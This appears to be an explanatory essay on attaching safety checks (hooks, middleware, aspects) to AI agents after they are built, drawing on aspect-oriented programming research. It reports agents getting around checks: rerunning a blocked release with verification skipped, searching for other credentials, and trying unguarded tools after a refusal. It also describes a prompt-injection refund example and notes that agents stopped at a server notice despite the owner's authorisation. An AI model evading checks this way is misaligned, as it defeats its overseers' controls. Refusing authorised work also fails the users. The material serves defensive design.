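# Can safety checks be added to AI agents after they are built? Evidence from aspect-oriented programming

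## Agents, safety checks and aspect-oriented programming

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as opening a file or sending an email, which ordinary software carries out. Organisations that run agents usually attach safety checks to them. A safety check is any code that observes, permits, refuses or changes what an agent does in order to prevent harm, such as an approval prompt or a list of permitted commands. Many checks are added late, because a company finds out which actions it wants to record or forbid only after it has built or bought an agent and put it to work. The company's developers would then rather attach the check from outside than rewrite the agent.

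Programmers wanted the same thing for other software long before agents existed. In *Aspect-Oriented Programming*, Kiczales, Lamping and colleagues (1997) proposed writing certain requirements once, in a separate place, and having a tool insert them wherever the program needs them. Error handling was one of their examples, and users of the method soon applied it to logging and security policies too. The method's long record of successes and failures is relevant to agents because the checks developers now attach to them have much the same parts.

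### One request, from the user to a tool and back

An office agent might have four tools. `read_file` opens a document on the company's drive, `send_email` sends a message, `post_to_web` publishes text on a website, and `run_shell` runs any command a person could type at the command line. An employee asks the agent to summarise the March sales report and email the summary to the accounts team.

The model does not access the drive or the mail server directly. According to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a model on its own has no memory between calls and can only output a request to use a tool. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its context, runs its actions and keeps its state. Some engineers use "harness" for the loop alone and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". The makers of coding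 agents such as Claude Code and Codex use "harness" for everything except the model, and this wider sense is more useful for discussing checks.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The office agent would go through it in the same way:

1. The harness assembles a prompt out of standing instructions, a definition of each tool (its name, description and parameters) and the employee's message.
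2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, meaning a structured request for the harness to do something. Here the model returns a call to `read_file`.
3. The harness runs the function behind `read_file` and appends the text of the report to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, which now returns a call to `send_email`.
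5. The harness runs `send_email`. The message leaves, and the harness appends a confirmation.
6. The model returns a plain message to the employee, and the loop stops.

The second tool call, in a slightly simplified version of the Codex format, would look like this:

```
{ "type": "function_call",
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": { "to": "accounts", "body": "March sales rose by ..." },
  "call_id": "call_2" }
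```

The harness labels the tool's output with the same `call_id` as the request, so the next prompt pairs each request with its result. Bolin noted that one user message can set off hundreds of tool calls. Most safety checks run after the model returns a tool call and before the harness acts on it, when the call has not yet affected the outside world.

### The main kinds of check and where they run

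In that gap, according to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a harness may apply permission checks, policy rules, argument validation or human approval. Users can often add their own. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists four coding agents (OpenHands, Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot) that all provide hooks, which are fixed places in the loop where the harness runs code that the user has supplied. The checks that people attach fall into roughly six kinds:

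- Logging records what the agent did. It can run after the tool has finished. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) has an agent whose logging hooks run in the background after each tool call, so that they do not slow the work.
- Spending limits cap what a run may cost. They run on both sides of the call to the model: in the design that Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, proposed, the check compares the remaining budget with its limit before the call and records the usage afterwards. LangChain, a software library for building agents, comes with ready-made limits on the number of model calls and tool calls.
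- Allowlists run just before a tool does. They compare its arguments with a list of permitted file paths, commands or web domains.
- Operator approval pauses the loop until a person answers. Rules usually decide which calls need a person. In the terminal agent just mentioned, the harness goes through the user's rules in order of priority, and the first match settles whether it approves the call, denies it, asks the user, or makes the user edit the command first.
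- Content classifiers judge text. One may scan the model's input for prompt injection, which means instructions that an attacker has planted in a document or message for the model to follow. Another may look for personal data.
- Provenance rules turn on where data came from and whether its source is trustworthy. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, gave the example of an email that is safe when its text depends only on a public document, and unsafe when it depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. Such a rule runs just before the email goes out, but it needs a record that other code has kept since the start of the run.

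A sentence in the model's instructions, such as "never send customer data outside the company", is not a check in this sense. *Securing AI agents*, a post by sasylabs, illustrates the difference with a customer-service agent whose instructions forbid refunds above $100 without a manager's approval. A customer writes that they are the system administrator and authorise a refund of $5,000. The model reads the rule and the message as one text, so the message can influence whether the model applies the rule. Code in the harness is not vulnerable to this kind of influence, although a check that relies on a second model's output partly is.

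### Scattered and tangled code

Suppose the office agent is already in use when the company adopts a rule that customer data must not leave the company. The obvious way to comply is to add a test to the code of each tool that can send something out. `send_email`, `post_to_web` and `run_shell` each get their own test, and the one for `run_shell` is more awkward to write because a shell command can send data in many ways.

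Programmers call the result scattered and tangled. It is scattered because the rule is now in three places, and anyone who revises the definition of customer data has to find them all. It is tangled because `send_email`, which used to deal only with mail, now also deals with data protection, and probably with logging and rate limits. A cross-cutting concern is a requirement whose code is needed in many modules and doesn't naturally belong in any one of them.

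In *Discussing Aspects of AOP* (2001), a panel discussion by Elrad, Aksit and colleagues, Harold Ossher compared dividing a program into modules to dividing a book into chapters. Each can be divided in only one way, so any concern that does not follow the division ends up spread across it. Mehmet Aksit added that cross-cutting is relative, because if the designers had divided the system by the scattered concern, the concern they originally divided it by would be scattered instead. Developers commonly divide agents by tool, but a safety requirement usually concerns an outcome, such as data leaving the company, that several tools can bring about. Developers could reorganise the office agent around what leaves the company, but then some other requirement, perhaps about who may open which file, would cut across the new arrangement.

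The problem gets worse over time, because if someone writes a fifth tool next year and forgets the test, no error message will appear. Eclipse's programming guide for AspectJ, the best-known aspect-oriented language, opens with the example of a security policy, which must apply uniformly to everything developers add later and may itself change. Protection can also be uneven from the start. Codex's sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a command can reach, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and Bolin wrote that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own guardrails.

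Model calls are a cause of tangling specific to agents. A single call involves security, cost, reliability and logging at once, as Yu observed, so the code for all four tends to collect around the same few lines. Yu found security code in 104 of the 200 source files of one agent framework, ZeroClaw.

### Aspect-oriented programming

Kiczales and colleagues, then at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, found an extreme case of tangling in their own work, in an image-processing component of a system for recognising printed characters. The clean version built complex filters from simple ones and took 768 lines, but it ran very slowly because every filter looped over the whole image and produced a new image. The efficient version merged loops and reused intermediate results, but it took 35,213 lines, and even a small change meant mentally untangling the code and tangling it up again.

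They argued that the problem arose because the two goals required combining code in different ways. Filters combine when one calls another, while loops merge when they have the same shape and sit next to each other in the flow of data. The programming language supported only procedure calls, so people had to merge the loops by hand. They instead wrote the filters in one program and the memory rules in others, and used a further program, the aspect weaver, to combine them. The new version came to 1,039 lines, plus a weaver of 3,520 lines that similar image-processing programs could share. It ran more slowly than the hand-tangled version but used less memory, and it was over 100 times faster than the clean version.

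This was their best result. The image processor scored 98 on their own measure of how much code the method saved, while their other applications scored from 2 upwards. They had not yet run a study with several programmers that could show a general benefit. The team had also first rewritten the filters' basic loops in a special form so that the weaver could recognise them.

Most of the vocabulary in use today comes from AspectJ, an extension of the Java language. Kiczales, Hilsdale and colleagues, in *An Overview of AspectJ*, set out its main terms:

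- A join point is a moment in a program's run at which extra code can attach, such as a call to a function. The program passes through each join point twice, once on the way into the action and once on the way out.
- A pointcut is an expression that selects a set of join points. It can also hand over values from them, such as the arguments of a call.
- Advice is the code that runs at the selected join points. Before advice runs on the way in and can stop the action only by raising an error. After advice runs on the way out. Around advice takes the place of the action, which then happens only if the advice reaches the instruction `proceed()`.
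- An aspect is a module that holds the pointcuts and advice for one concern.

Weaving is the step that joins aspects to the base program, the system they attach to. It can happen when a compiler translates the program or while the program runs.

Suppose the office agent's developers wrote it in Java and put its four tools in a class named `OfficeTools`. An aspect that logs every tool call would then look like this:

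```
aspect ToolLog {
  pointcut anyTool(): call(* OfficeTools.*(..));

  before(): anyTool() {
    Log.write("about to run " + thisJoinPoint);
  }
}
```

The asterisks and dots match any result, function name and arguments, so one line selects all four tools. The log would also cover a fifth tool in the same class with no further work. Researchers use the term quantification for making one statement about many places in a program. The programmer who writes `send_email` need not know that the log exists, a property called obliviousness.

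### The same parts in an agent harness

Few people who build agents talk about aspects. sasylabs made the connection explicitly, arguing that decorators, middleware and interceptors, all common in current software, are aspect-oriented programming under other names. Two widely used systems support this argument.

| Term | AspectJ | Claude Code hooks | LangChain middleware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join point | a function call, a field access and so on | a hook event, such as the moment before a tool call | a model call, a tool call, or the start or end of a run |
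| Pointcut | an expression such as `call(...)` | a matcher, usually on the tool's name | the developer's choice of hook |
| Advice | before, after or around | a handler: a script, a web service or a prompt to a model | the body of `before_model`, `after_model` or `wrap_tool_call` |
| Aspect | an `aspect` module | entries in a settings file | a middleware class |
| Weaving | the compiler inserts the advice | the harness runs matching handlers when an event fires | the developer passes a list of middleware when creating the agent |

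Anthropic's reference for Claude Code works through an example of a hook. The model calls the shell tool, named "Bash", with the command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The call triggers the event `PreToolUse`. A matcher checks whether the tool's name is "Bash", and a narrower condition checks whether the command begins with `rm`. Both match, so the harness runs the user's script and passes it the details of the call. The script finds `rm -rf` and returns "deny", so the harness blocks the call and gives the model the reason. If the script had returned nothing, the call would still have been subject to the normal permission rules. Anthropic describes the narrower condition as best-effort and advises developers to use the permission system for any call that must be blocked with certainty.

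The middleware described in LangChain's *Custom middleware* documentation is even closer to aspect-oriented programming. A `wrap_tool_call` function receives the request and a handler that carries it out, and it may call that handler once, several times (to retry after an error) or not at all. This is around advice, and the handler corresponds to `proceed()`. The documentation also recommends middleware for "cross-cutting concerns" such as rate limiting and audit logging.

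Unlike AspectJ's join points, hooks exist only where the developers of the harness defined an event. In *SemaClaw* (2026), for example, these events are the start and end of a task, the moments before and after a tool call, permission requests, outgoing messages and errors. AspectJ takes its join points from the Java language, so a call between two functions can be one even if the program's author never planned for anything to be attached there. FORGE, built by Palumbo and colleagues, is closer to aspect-oriented programming because its weaver modifies the agent so that each action with an outside effect first goes to a separate monitor.

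### A rule for the office agent

The company's rule on customer data can now become an aspect, with one pointcut and one piece of advice on `send_email`:

```
aspect CustomerDataRule {
  pointcut outgoingMail(String to, String body):
    call(String OfficeTools.send_email(String, String)) && args(to, body);

  String around(String to, String body): outgoingMail(to, body) {
    if (Staff.isOutsider(to) && CustomerData.appearsIn(body))
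      return "Refused: customer data must not leave the company.";
    return proceed(to, body);
  }
}
```

An employee asks the agent to email a list of customers to an outside consultant. The model returns a call to `send_email`, and the harness starts to run it. The pointcut matches the call and passes the recipient and the text to the advice. Both tests are true, so the advice returns the refusal without calling `proceed`, and the code that sends mail never runs. The harness appends the refusal to the prompt, as it would any other result. Hooks in coding agents have the same effect. According to *YUL* (2026), the model receives the hook's message instead of the tool's result and can try again with a corrected call. The second attempt might be an email without the customers' names, or it might be a call to `post_to_web`.

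The aspect required no changes to the code of `send_email`. Whether it keeps customer data inside the company depends on five conditions. Developers must be able to state the rule separately from the agent's ordinary work (separability). The check must reach every action that could break the rule (coverage), and it does not yet reach `post_to_web` or `run_shell`. The check must have the information it needs when it runs (information), but `CustomerData.appearsIn` has only the text of one email and no record of where that text came from. It must keep selecting the right actions as the agent changes (stability), but if a developer renames `send_email`, the pointcut will select nothing. Other checks on the same call must not change what this one does (independence).

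## What it means for a program to be oblivious

*Aspect-Oriented Programming is Quantification and Obliviousness*, a 2000 workshop paper by Filman and Friedman, argues that these two properties together define aspect-oriented programming. A colleague, Tzilla Elrad, had asked them whether publish-and-subscribe systems, in which one component announces events and others sign up to receive them, count as aspect-oriented. As a test, they proposed that an aspect-oriented language lets people write statements of the form "In programs P, whenever condition C arises, perform action A", where the programmers who wrote P did nothing to prepare for the statement. For the customer-data rule, P is the office agent, C is a call to `send_email` that would carry customer data to an outsider, and A is refusing the call.

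They used a traffic simulation to explain why cooperation between programmers is not enough. The screen must update whenever something moves. The designers could put the update in a general class of movable objects and ask everyone who writes a specific type of object to call it at the end of their `move` function. Those programmers would not need to know what the call does, but they would have to remember to make it. Some will forget, and sometimes the program already exists or belongs to someone else. A similar problem occurs in ZeroClaw, the agent framework that Yu analysed. It has a standard interface for reporting events, but code in 68 files bypasses the interface and writes to the log directly.

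Filman and Friedman summed up the idea in a slogan: "Just program like you always do", and someone will be able to add the aspects later. They concluded that better aspect-oriented systems are more oblivious. But they wanted application programmers to be "mostly oblivious", because an application sometimes has to pass information to an aspect. For example, if an aspect gives better service to urgent tasks, the application has to mark which tasks are urgent. They also advised against using aspects for a concern that affects exactly one place in the code and will not spread. A direct call is simpler in that case. Some agent harnesses run every tool through a single function, so a rule that applies to all tool calls may need only a line of code there.

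### Four degrees

A program cannot be aware or unaware of anything, so "oblivious" really describes the people who wrote it, and they can be unaware of different things. Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2005), in *Information Hiding Interfaces for Aspect-Oriented Design*, a study of a networking program called HyperCast, distinguished four degrees:

- Language-level obliviousness means that the base program's text has no mark at the places where an aspect applies. The office agent has it, because the pointcut in `CustomerDataRule` selects `send_email` from outside.
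- Feature obliviousness means that the base programmers may know that someone will attach aspects, and may prepare for them, but do not know what the aspects will do. A harness developer who provides an event before every tool call, for users not yet known, is in this position.
- Designer obliviousness means that the base programmers can ignore aspects altogether. The office agent has it if its developers finished the four tools before anyone thought of the rule and nobody had to revise the tools for it.
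- Pure obliviousness runs in both directions, so the aspect's author is as unaware of the base program as the base programmers are of the aspect. The customer-data rule fails this test. Its author had to know that a function named `send_email` exists, that its first argument is the recipient and that its second is the text.

No check on a particular kind of action can achieve pure obliviousness, because its author has to know how that action appears in the system. A filter on the company's network connection comes closest, because its author needs to know the format of web requests but nothing about the agent.

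The degrees do not form a ladder. Suppose the company asks tool authors to label any function that can send data out:

```
@SendsDataOut
String send_email(String to, String body) { ... }
```

The pointcut can now select every labeled function, whatever its name. Because the label is a mark in the base program, the program no longer has language-level obliviousness. It still has feature obliviousness, since a tool author can apply the label correctly without knowing which rules use it.

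Yu's design gives up both. The annotation above `execute_shell` names the rate-limiting aspect and sets its limit at 100 calls an hour. In a trial with eight functions, eight such lines replaced about 195 lines of inconsistent code, and a new tool needs one line where it used to need 12 to 15. But the author of the new tool still has to remember to add that line. Yu also wrote that developers could add a new concern, such as a data-protection law, without changing the agent's logic, but with this design they would have to add a line above each function the law affects. In slides on *The Paradoxical Success of Aspect-Oriented Programming*, Östlund warns that annotations for a concern found nearly everywhere may become as annoying as the scattered code they replaced.

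| How the company attaches its rule | Mark in the tool's code | Tool author knows what the rule does | Someone has to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointcut on the name `send_email` | no | no | nobody |
| General label, such as `@SendsDataOut` | yes | no | tool author |
| Annotation that names the rule | yes | yes | tool author |
| Hook in the harness | no | no | harness developer |
| Filter on the network connection | no | no | nobody in the agent's team |

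### Who is unaware in an agent system

Riely (2004), in *Formal AOP*, called obliviousness a two-edged sword. The people who supply code should be able to ignore aspects, so that others can attach them anywhere. The people who call that code should also be able to ignore aspects, because they can trust the code to keep its contract. An agent system has more parties, since one company may write the harness and another the tools, and a model chooses the actions.

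The harness developer is usually not oblivious. In reply to Elrad, Filman and Friedman said that a publish-and-subscribe system counts as aspect-oriented if its components already communicate through events, but not if programmers have to add events for aspects. Claude Code's `PreToolUse` event exists so that users can attach code to it, so by this test its hooks don't count as aspect-oriented. The difference matters in practice because some frameworks offer no point at which to refuse an action before it happens. The library in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) applies one policy across several agent frameworks without importing code from any of them. A small adapter translates a refusal into the form each framework uses, such as returning "false" or not calling the next function. The library comes with a table of the places where enforcement is impossible.

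Tool authors can be much less involved. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) put a checker between the model and its tools and left the tools unchanged. Somebody still had to describe the tools, and for one set of tests the team prepared reviewed contracts for 199 tools, recording which arguments each accepts and what it can read or change. The checker blocked tools whose effects it could not model, including general shell commands. Obliviousness here moved work from the tool authors to the people writing the check, who may know the tools less well.

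The model can also be oblivious to a check. In LeanGuard, it receives ordinary tool descriptions and no information about the checker until a call fails, although in the customer-service tests its instructions did contain the policy in plain language. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, instead gives the model standing instructions for responding to a denial, for instance by suggesting a workaround that avoids the forbidden resource or by asking the user. This preparation takes a few sentences of text and no change to any program, so losing obliviousness matters far less for the model than for tool authors.

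### What a model does with a refusal

When around advice blocks a call in an ordinary program, the calling code gets back a value or an error. That code then does whatever its programmer wrote for that case, such as retrying, reporting a failure or crashing. A model, by contrast, can devise a response that nobody programmed, and builders of agents now rely on this.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, itself a language model, that reviews risky tool calls in place of a person. When it blocks a call, the harness returns the denial to the main model with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the model and asks the user. The classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, but the model can usually recover by retrying, where each error might otherwise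 have ended a long task. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Anthropic has since made this mode standard on several subscription plans. Cursor's coding agent also receives an explanation when its classifier blocks something, and Cursor reported that only about 7% of chats in its comparable mode interrupt the user.

Sankar and colleagues measured the effect of the explanation by running five models on simulated customer-service tasks with no checker, with a checker that reported only that the call had not run, and with a checker that also named the broken rule and gave a hint. Without the checker, the models carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, and with it they carried out none. Average task success was 72.7% with no checker, 68.9% with the bare denial and 70.9% with the explanation. The explanation also reduced repeated attempts at blocked calls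 and increased the number of recovered actions from 34 to 48.

Four of the five models did better with the explanation, but the largest fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. The team ran each task once per version, with some randomness in the models' output, so a difference of a few points for one model may be chance. A second model judging the conversations flagged slightly more breaches of the full written policy with explanations (6.5%) than with bare denials (5.6%). The team treats that measure as approximate, and the gap is too small to support much of a conclusion.

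An agent can use the same flexibility to get around a check. In one incident Anthropic recorded, a command to release software failed a preliminary test, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips verification. In another, the agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, so each new attempt is another chance for the classifier to err. Aspect-oriented programmers could leave a route unguarded if the base program never used it, but after a refusal an agent may try a route it has never used before, such as `post_to_web`.

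Some designers therefore tell the model very little. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint in front of a company's data that reports only that a request failed, without naming the rule or giving a reason. In the paper's main comparison across four models, the share of trials with a leak or a forbidden action fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, but the share in which the agent fulfilled its task also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. The opaque refusals were not tested separately from the rest of the system, so their effect on task completion is unknown. In one trial, the agent still inferred protected information from the number of records left after filtering.

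A check can work simply because the agent reads it. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent had to find out how much disk space a server had free. The server displayed a notice telling agents to stay out, but the login worked and nothing blocked the command. Some Claude Code agents stopped, even though their instructions stated that the server's owner had authorised the task. An ordinary base program obeys a notice only if its programmer wrote code to handle it. But the notice is only a request to the model, with the same weakness as any other sentence in the model's input.

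### The case for obliviousness

Companies often run agents that they did not write and cannot modify. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested a system that applies one policy in four places: a wrapper around each tool function, a gateway in front of a tool server, a network proxy and a coding agent's hook. Operators use the proxy for agents whose code they do not control. In 1,865 comparisons, the other three places gave the same decision as the wrapper. Five further cases exposed a fault in the hook, which failed to check calls against the policy when they contained a very large whole number. A single policy can therefore cover agents whether or not their developers prepared for it, at least in this one system, which Shaw built and tested on synthetic requests. Because it sits outside the agent, however, the proxy has access only to a request's destination and the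 top level of its contents, and it could not carry 367 of the 1,540 test cases.

Obliviousness also lets separate teams work without waiting for each other. In Millstone and colleagues' design, the owner of a data source limits what any agent may do with it. The builder of an agent can add restrictions but cannot remove the owner's. The owner does not have to review each agent's code or persuade each builder to include a check. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes the same division inside one application, with a shared layer that handles human approval so that each component does not have to implement its own. The proposal requires all relevant access to tools, data and outside services to go through that layer.

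Policies also change more often than the code they govern, and an aspect keeps each policy in one place. In ZeroClaw, by contrast, programmers wrote the check that keeps an agent inside its permitted folders in three different ways. Yu pointed out that a fix to one may never reach the others.

### Steimann's objection

Steimann (2006), in *The paradoxical success of aspect-oriented programming*, argued that the method owed its popularity to a mistaken belief that it improved modularity and the structure of code. In Steimann's view, it works against the purposes of both, which are independent development and understandable programs, and this could not be fixed.

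The argument is about interfaces. A module's interface declares what goes in and what comes out, so two teams can work on either side of it as long as each keeps to the declaration. According to its interface, `send_email` sends a message. Once the customer-data rule is in place, the function may return a refusal without sending anything, and a developer who reads its code will not find out why. The tool's author, in turn, cannot see what the rule depends on. In a normal function call, the caller knows which values the other code uses because it passes them explicitly, whereas an aspect specifies for itself which values to take. The author of `send_email` could start sending the text of long messages as attachments without knowing that the rule inspects only the `body` argument.

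In a small example from Riely, one class inherits a function that does nothing, and another defines its own version, which only calls the inherited one. A programmer would treat the two as interchangeable, but an aspect attached to the function can make them behave differently. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which AI agents maintain a program. One agent adds a security aspect that slows the system down. Later agents see only the local code, mistake the delay for a hardware fault and write patches for it. An agent could find the aspect by searching the whole project, but it would need some reason to do so.

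Defenders of aspects have proposed editing tools that show where advice applies. According to Östlund's slides, such tools can mark where advice might run, but not where and when it will. Another remedy is to use general labels like `@SendsDataOut`, which work as an interface because the programmer knows that something may happen at the marked places. According to the slides, the result is then little different from an ordinary function call. That is a fair criticism of a new programming method, but it matters less to a company that wants its rule enforced and doesn't need the technique to be new. However, the company can no longer attach the rule without help from the developers of the agent's tools.

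General advice can do anything, including replacing one action with another, but many safety checks can only refuse an action. With such a check, the tool either runs as written or does not run. Developers can reason about that without reading the check, provided they expect that any call may be refused. This answers much of the complaint about understanding. It does little for independent development, because the check still depends on names and arguments that the tool's author may change. Later evidence supports Steimann on this point. Ferrari and colleagues (2010) found that obliviousness made faults more likely as aspect-oriented programs evolved. The success in Steimann's title did not last either. Looking back after two decades, Träris, Balsacq and Lerbs wrote that aspect-oriented programming had never seen broad adoption outside academia.

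### The claim as an argument

The promise that someone can add a safety check later is easier to test when written as an explicit argument. Its premises generalize the five conditions on the customer-data rule. The argument is reconstructed from Filman and Friedman's formula and the problems that later researchers encountered. Neither these researchers nor the builders of agent checks state it in this form.

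1. Separability: the check's author can state the safety concern, and what to do about it, apart from the agent's ordinary work.
2. Coverage: every action that could violate the concern passes through a place that the author can name.
3. Information: the facts that decide whether an action is acceptable are available at that place when the check runs.
4. Stability: the name keeps selecting the right actions as the agent, its tools and its harness change.
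5. Independence: the check works in the same way when other checks apply to the same action.

Conclusion: developers can add the check after the agent exists, without redesigning the agent, and the check will keep enforcing the concern.

Most of these premises are implicit in the formula "whenever condition C arises, perform action A". The first is that C and A can be written separately. The second, third and fourth require C to include every relevant action, depend only on facts that the check can obtain, and continue to fit a program that other people are editing. The fifth concerns what happens when several such statements share the same C. Because a model can respond to a refusal by trying a different action, the second premise also has to cover actions that the agent would never have tried without the check.

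A premise can be true because the agent happens to be built that way or because someone arranged it. If every message leaves the office agent through one function because that was the simplest way to write it, coverage takes no extra work and the company can attach its rule from outside. If the developers must first rewrite the tools to send all outgoing data through one function, the rule may work just as well, but only because they redesigned part of the agent for it.

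## Which safety concerns can be separated from the agent's work

Separability can fail even when the other four conditions hold. A developer may find every action relevant to a check but be unable to decide what should happen after a violation without knowing what the program was trying to do. Kienzle and Guerraoui describe this problem in *AOP* (2002), where they tried to add transactions to programs written without them.

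A transaction groups several actions so that either all of them take effect or none does. If something goes wrong partway, the system aborts the transaction and undoes its changes. Other transactions cannot see a transaction's intermediate results until it finishes, a property called isolation. A company that wants to undo everything an agent did in a failed task is asking for the task to run as a transaction.

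### Adding transactions afterwards

Kienzle and Guerraoui used AspectJ together with OPTIMA, their own software for running transactions. They set themselves three goals, starting with the most ambitious:

- Semantics: programmers write the program without thinking about transactions, and an aspect makes it transactional automatically.
- Interfaces: programmers know about the transactions, but the calls that begin, commit (complete) or abort them are in an aspect.
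- Mechanisms: aspects contain only the machinery that locks data and records how to undo changes.

They concluded that separating the semantics was impossible. One of their examples has two threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time, moving money between accounts A and B:

```
Thread 1                                Thread 2
A.deposit(amount)                       B.deposit(amount)
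while (B.getBalance() <= amount) { }    while (A.getBalance() <= amount) { }
B.withdraw(amount)                      A.withdraw(amount)
```

Each thread deposits money into one account, waits until the other account holds enough, then withdraws from it. This works without transactions because each thread's deposit can supply the money the other is waiting for.

Now suppose an aspect puts each thread in its own transaction. Thread 1 deposits into A and Thread 2 into B. Isolation hides both deposits until the transactions finish, so neither thread can read the balance it needs, and both wait forever. Restarting one thread does not help. If Thread 1 gets ahead, it deposits into A, finds too little money in B and keeps checking. Thread 2 then cannot deposit into B, because that would change a balance Thread 1 has already read.

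A simpler transfer, in which each thread withdraws from one account and then deposits into the other, can also deadlock, but the system can fix that by aborting one transaction and rerunning it. This doesn't work in the harder case because the threads depend on each other's results. They would have to share one transaction, and an aspect would first have to detect every group of threads that cooperates in this way. Kienzle and Guerraoui considered this infeasible for reasonably complex applications.

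Irreversible actions were another obstacle. A program that controls a forge cannot unshape a piece of metal, and removing an alert from a screen doesn't help if someone has already acted on it. The system can delay such actions until the transaction commits, provided they cannot fail at that point. But no tool can identify irreversible actions automatically, so someone who knows the application has to do it.

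### Separate files, shared meaning

Kienzle and Guerraoui could separate transaction interfaces from the program's ordinary code, but the resulting code was confusing. For example, a transfer should abort when the account has too little money. The account's ordinary code detects the shortage, but the call that aborts the transaction is in the aspect. They therefore had the aspect abort the transaction whenever an error leaves the function. Anyone who edits the function has to know that raising an error now also undoes earlier work. The function can also fail in a new way, such as when a remote server is unreachable when the transaction commits, and its callers may not be prepared to handle that.

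Kienzle and Guerraoui had the most success separating the mechanisms of transactions, such as locking and recovery. Aspects could choose the method of each for the whole program, for one class or for one function. Programmers could also declare which operations do not conflict, so that more transactions could run at once. For example, reading an account's interest rate does not normally conflict with a deposit. But if the bank starts paying better rates on large balances, a deposit can change the rate. The declaration is then wrong, and transactions lose their guarantees until someone corrects it. Kienzle and Guerraoui concluded that physically separating the transaction code does not make it independent of what the application does, and that the same person should write the application and apply the transactions to it.

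An undo feature for the office agent would have the same weakness. Its author might ignore `read_file` because reading a document changes nothing. If a developer later makes `read_file` notify the document's owner, that assumption becomes false even though the undo code hasn't changed.

Kienzle and Guerraoui called their initial intuition biased and noted that they had studied two concerns (concurrency and failures), one way of handling them, one aspect language and a set of scenarios from their own field. Other techniques might succeed, and they meant the paper as a warning to newcomers with high expectations. Their explanation is more general than their evidence. In their view, concurrency and failures are part of what a program models, since a bank account's job includes refusing a transfer when the balance is too low, while tracing a program's calls is not part of what it models. They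 suggested that programmers can probably separate safely only concerns outside the meaning of the objects, such as debugging and display, and left others to draw the exact line.

Kienzle kept working on the mechanisms. Duala-Ekoko and Kienzle (2007), in *AO Challenge, Part II*, described AspectOPTIMA, a set of ten small aspects that programmers can combine into complete schemes for locking and recovery. `Copyable` duplicates an object, `Versioned` uses it to keep several copies of the object's state, `Recoverable` uses those to restore an earlier state, and `AutoRecoverable` saves a copy automatically before each change. One line attaches an aspect to a class, along with every other aspect it needs:

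```
declare parents: Account implements IAutoRecoverable;
```

AspectOPTIMA's aspects are reusable, so an application's programmers no longer have to write the transaction mechanisms themselves. But the aspects still depend on information about what the application's code does. Each function needs a label stating whether it reads or changes the object, and other code has to mark where a transaction begins and ends. Some of the aspects also have to behave differently when others are present, and safety checks have the same problem.

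### Classes of advice

Other researchers tried to define more precisely which aspects leave a program's meaning unchanged. Clifton and Leavens proposed a simple division in a workshop paper in the *FOAL 2002 Proceedings*, edited by Leavens and Cytron (2002). In *A design discipline and language features for modular reasoning in aspect-oriented programs*, Clifton (2005) developed this division into a proposal for extending AspectJ.

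A spectator is an aspect that does not change the behaviour of any other module. It may change only its own data and shared outputs such as printed messages, and it must not alter control flow into or out of the functions it applies to. If it uses around advice, the advice must call `proceed` exactly once on every path, with the original arguments, and return the original result. An assistant is an aspect without these restrictions.

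Programmers can ignore spectators when they reason about their own code. An assistant takes effect in a module only if that module, or one that calls it, accepts it by name with a line such as `accept CustomerDataRule;`. A single file can also accept an assistant for a whole package of modules. Clifton and Leavens did not require modules to accept spectators, because programmers would then have to edit every module they wanted to trace. Clifton showed formally that a compiler can check the restrictions on spectators, except that it cannot tell in general whether advice will finish, so a spectator caught in an endless loop would still block the program.

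Katz, in *Aspect Categories and Classes of Temporal Properties*, drew finer distinctions. Katz represented a program as a graph in which each node is a state, meaning the values of all its variables and its position in the code, and each arrow is a step. Attaching an aspect produces a new graph. For the first two classes below, Katz ignored the aspect's own variables and compared the new graph with the original:

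- With a spectative aspect, the graph is the same except that some states repeat while the advice runs.
- With a regulative aspect, some states may repeat and some arrows disappear. The aspect can delay a step or end the run, but it cannot skip a step and continue with the next one.
- A weakly invasive aspect may change the program's variables. But whenever the program's own code takes a step, it starts from a state that the original program could have reached, perhaps with different inputs.
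- Other invasive aspects may leave the program in states that it could never have reached before.

Katz then proved which properties of the original program survive in each class. The proofs use temporal logic, in which `G p` means that p is true in every state from now on and `F q` means that q will eventually be true. In logic, a safety property is any property that limits what may happen, whether or not it concerns harm. For example, `G(not leaked)` means that no data ever leaks. A liveness property guarantees that something will happen. For example, `G(request ⇒ F reply)` means that every request eventually gets a reply. An existence property means that some possible run reaches a given state.

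| Class | What survives from the original program |
|---|---|
| Spectative | all safety, liveness and existence properties |
| Regulative | all safety properties, and the aspect may add new ones |
| Weakly invasive | any condition true in every state, if the advice also preserves it |
| Other invasive | in general nothing, until someone analyses the combined program |

These results concern properties of the original program's own variables. They exclude statements about elapsed time or the next state, because any advice takes time and adds states. Regulative aspects matter most for security, since people often add them to make bad states unreachable. However, the program may then no longer finish what it started.

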